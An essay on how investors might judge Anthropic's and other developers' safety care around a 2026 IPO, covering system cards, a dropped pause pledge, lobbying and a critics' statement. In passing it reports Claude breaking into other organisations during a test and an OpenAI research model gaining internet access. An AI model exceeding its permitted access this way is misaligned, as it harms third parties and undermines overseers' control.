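When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes what the model can do and how they tested it for danger. These cards can be long and candid, and an investor who reads several from one company can see whether it reports embarrassing results. But the company chooses the tests and writes them up. Wan and colleagues found that developers often explain too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen.

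Even attentive readers can struggle to establish basic facts. The safety index's reviewers found that no company had run trials to measure how much its current flagship model would help people cause harm. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in such trials for biology. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's trials used other models or came later, but an outsider cannot easily check whether they did.

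Outside testers should help, but they often depend on the developer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of their testers, and other companies say little about whether testers are free to publish what they find. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after many of its own staff had been using the model for some time, so the tests would have come too late if the model had been dangerous enough to cause harm inside the company.

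METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced models, has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risks its models pose. It questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A reviewer that publicly accepts a conclusion while criticising the reasoning is more believable than one that approves everything. However, this kind of review mostly tests an argument, whereas an audit would check whether the company had done what it claimed. One of the safety index's experts wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit". To judge how much weight a review deserves, an investor needs to know what the reviewers could see, whether they could talk to staff without managers present, and who could stop them publishing. The investor should also consider that the review describes today's risk, while a shareholder may own the company for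 decades.

Leaks and resignations are valuable because the company does not choose them. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported his warning that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. But he revealed no hidden accident. *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter amuseonx, points out that he answered "No, not yet" when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, and concludes that he offered a forecast rather than a disclosure.

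A forecast from someone who has worked at two developers is useful to an investor who wants to know how those developers will behave under pressure. But it is one person's view, and a few of Anthropic's thousands of employees would probably resign in protest even if the company were as careful as possible.

The absence of complaints from a company's staff is also weak evidence that it is well managed, because legal agreements may be keeping them silent. The safety index's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that forbids a former employee to criticise the company.

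Outsiders got a look at Anthropic's lobbying when a draft bill it had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. Critics objected that the bill would override parts of state law while making it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants, that any override should be narrow, and that Anthropic would revise the wording. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz found this reply better than a defence of the text but still unacceptable, because Anthropic had always said that only a very strong federal standard could justify overriding the states. Although a draft is not a final position, the company wrote this one for legislators, not the public, which makes it better evidence of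 its priorities than a blog post would be.

### A dropped promise and a pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it would manage risks as its models improved. The company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of danger without the required protections. This promise could have forced Anthropic to pause even while its competitors carried on, as Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) explains.

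In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. The new version of the policy sets goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral promises to stop no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His reasoning is respectable, since a pause by one developer might only let a less careful one take the lead.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The blogger does not claim that the money caused the change. Competitors' models also improved a great deal in those years, so Kaplan's explanation fits the timing just as well.

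The more likely a careful company would have been to make the same change, the less the change should lower an investor's opinion. Suppose an investor was 89% confident that Anthropic was careful, and that 60% of careless companies would drop such a promise. The investor's confidence falls to 87% if Kaplan's argument would persuade half of careful companies to drop it, and to 73% if it would persuade a fifth of them.

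The evidence on whether good intentions survive competition is worse than either figure suggests. The promise was useful because it would bind Anthropic even when competitors were ahead or close behind, and Anthropic withdrew it for that reason. An investor who had relied on the promise lost that protection, even if the people who withdrew it were honest.

The safety index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since supported the idea of a slowdown, but only if developers in several countries stop at the same time, and neither has offered to stop first.

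Yet OpenAI did pause on its own in the autumn of 2026. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Associated Press that it had recently stopped training its most advanced models, and that making AI safe "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI gave the dates as September 20 to October 1 and explained that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

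The pause was costly, but OpenAI paused because something had gone wrong, and accidents happen more often at careless companies. Suppose that 20% of careful companies and 50% of careless ones have such an accident, and that 80% of the careful companies pause afterwards, compared with 20% of the careless ones. Then 16% of all careful companies have an accident and pause, compared with 10% of all careless ones. An investor who initially thought OpenAI was 50% likely to be careful should now put that at about 62%. Stopping for 11 days is also a much easier test than stopping for six months while a competitor takes the lead.

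Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, publicly listed recent actions by Anthropic that made him doubt the company. They included about $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the change to the scaling policy and the draft bill. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins at other organisations on a badly configured test. Anthropic later withdrew part of the letter.

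Amodei answered with a list of things Anthropic had done for safety at real cost to its business. For example:

- Its filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that competitors advertise their own looser ones to biologists.
- It had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protection against their use in hacking.
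- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries.
- It supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

Amodei described the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better. His main defence was that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the front.

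Asking how much likelier each act would be from a careful company than from a careless one is better than counting the items on each list, because each man chose his own. The computing deals are almost no evidence, since any company trying to lead would sign them. The biological filters are strong evidence of care, because they annoy paying customers every day. The delay of Mythos is good evidence if Anthropic was free to release the model sooner. Mowshowitz agrees that these acts required sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic was forced to act by other considerations, some of which the public could not see.

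The letter to Congress matters because investors depend on what developers disclose about accidents, and this developer later partly withdrew the account it had given legislators. The explanation was also less critical of Claude than of the people who had set up the test.

### The November 2026 statement and its critics' case

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. This public statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company admits could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

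At least 80 people had signed by that day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They include Oliver Hart, who argued with Luigi Zingales that companies should serve their shareholders' moral preferences, and Christopher Kutz, a philosopher who has written about complicity. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* notes that the signatories include both supporters of faster AI development and people who want to slow it down.

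Such a broad coalition shows that people in more than one camp dislike Anthropic's image, but the signatories may have had very different reasons for signing. Some also have interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

Most of the charges were already public. An investor who knew about the policy change and the lobbying in October should not have counted them again in November just because 80 people repeated them in a statement. The new information is that many well-informed people consider these facts serious enough to condemn the company. As Exame points out, the statement is an accusation about conduct, not a technical test of the models.

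It also does not compare developers. The organisers write that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, one of the experts who did the institute's grading, both signed four months after it had ranked Anthropic first. Their signatures do not contradict that ranking, because the top grade was a C+.

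Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but boast to prospective investors "in private" that self-improving AI gives them an advantage. Anthropic made part of that pitch publicly, however. Its IPO filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, so people buying shares could see this claim as well as the warnings.

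Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute and signed the statement, had earlier argued at greater length online that Anthropic is untrustworthy. He reports there that two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and the FTX executive Nishad Singh, came away believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic described as advancing that frontier. When someone raised this with Anthropic employees, some replied that the company had never made an explicit commitment.

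The misunderstanding may have been innocent, but these investors got something this important wrong even though they were rich, well connected and had access to the chief executive. A promise that matters to an investor's decision should be in writing.

Samin also accuses Anthropic of putting hidden clauses in severance agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills in California and New York. He complains that Anthropic promised in 2023 to sound the alarm if AI was too dangerous to continue with, but never explained how it would recognise this. Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down partly answers that complaint, though it came later. Some of Samin's evidence comes from people he does not name, and he labels at least one claim speculative.

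Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. The closest it has come to a reply is Amodei's earlier answer to Calvin, that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size escaped harsh criticism. In September a spokesperson had told City AM (*Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases. Neither response addresses the charge that Anthropic exploits a reputation for safety it no longer deserves.

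### Investing without knowing

An investor who has read all this might still put the chance that Anthropic is careful anywhere from 30% to 90%. Different investors can reasonably respond to that uncertainty in different ways.

One approach is for investors to investigate a company in proportion to their stake. If they spent a thousandth of their investment on this, someone with 100 shares bought at the offer price would spend $8.30, or perhaps half an hour of reading. A pension fund with $250 million of shares would spend $250,000, enough to hire a specialist for a year. Amazon would spend about $18 million and could pay for its own team of testers. Founding backers should investigate much more than this rule suggests, because the company may not exist without their money.

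It also helps to look first for evidence that could change the decision. An investor who starts at 50% confidence and will invest only at 75% can skip the pledges, because on the figures above even a good pledge would raise their confidence only to 58%.

Most people will have to rely on someone else's judgement, as they do with doctors and accountants. This is sensible if they know who the evaluator is and how it gets its information and money. Some of that money may come from people with ties to the developer. For example, Anthropic's early backer Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the newsletter amuseonx reports that a philanthropic fund associated with him recommended $516,000 for Calvin's group in 2025. The newsletter treats such connections as grounds for suspicion. But the institute's leaders and Calvin have both criticised Anthropic severely, so if the money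 was meant to secure favourable treatment, it has not done so.

Investors should choose an evaluator before seeing any ratings, because ratings differ enough that someone who has already decided to buy can usually find a favorable one.

A person who declines to invest does not need to know whether Anthropic is careful. Declining is simplest for someone who can earn a similar return elsewhere. It is less obviously safe for an investor with real influence, because it may leave the decisions to people who worry less.

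Investors can also decide in advance what would make them sell. Samin asks Anthropic's employees whether they can say in advance what evidence would make them leave. One employee, replying to another critical essay, disputed many of its facts but said they would quit if the company crossed any of the lines they had written down. A shareholder could similarly resolve to sell if Anthropic stops letting outsiders review its risk reports or conceals a serious accident. The conditions have to concern something an outsider can observe. "If it stops being careful" would never trigger a sale, because the investor could always read the evidence another way. Many of the developers' own safety thresholds are too vague to use because they rarely contain numbers, as the safety index's reviewers complained.

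### When ignorance is an excuse

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. People have suggested that it may not be safe. He considers an expensive overhaul, then talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages the ship has survived. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes the ship is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

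An investor who reads only the founders' essays and their admirers' replies resembles the shipowner in Clifford's "The Ethics of Belief", who convinced himself that his ship was safe without having it inspected. But an ordinary shareholder cannot inspect a developer's models as the shipowner could have inspected his ship, so an investor who looked at the available evidence and still misjudged the company has a much better excuse than he did.

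That excuse is more limited than it seems, however, because an investor who does not know whether a developer will cause a disaster may still know that nobody can rule one out. If the shipowner had been unable to inspect the ship, he could still have been blamed for selling tickets, though not for failing to find the rotten timber.

Philosophers disagree about how far careless ignorance makes people blameworthy. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen, because he hasn't read the journal that would have warned him. He meant well, so any fault seems to lie in his earlier failure to read. Gideon Rosen's *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) argues that ignorance is blameworthy only if it goes back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong. On that view, a fund manager who never realised that he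 ought to ask about safety would be blameless. Many people will find this too generous, because it excuses those who care too little about safety to consider whether they should ask.

A nurse whose pension fund holds a little Anthropic stock has a good excuse for not assessing the company's values and judgement. Forming a serious opinion would take her weeks and change almost nothing. The excuse is weaker for the fund's trustees, who have advisers they could at least ask. A venture investor has almost no excuse, because investigating founders is the job. An investor who spent months examining a developer's revenue and only an afternoon on its safety chose not to learn more about its safety.

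Whether an investor has an excuse also depends on when they invested. The people who funded Anthropic in 2021 had no record to judge, and could not have known that it would promise in 2023 to pause and drop that promise in 2026. By the IPO, the dropped promise had been in the news for nine months, so nobody who bought shares then could reasonably claim to have relied on the promise.
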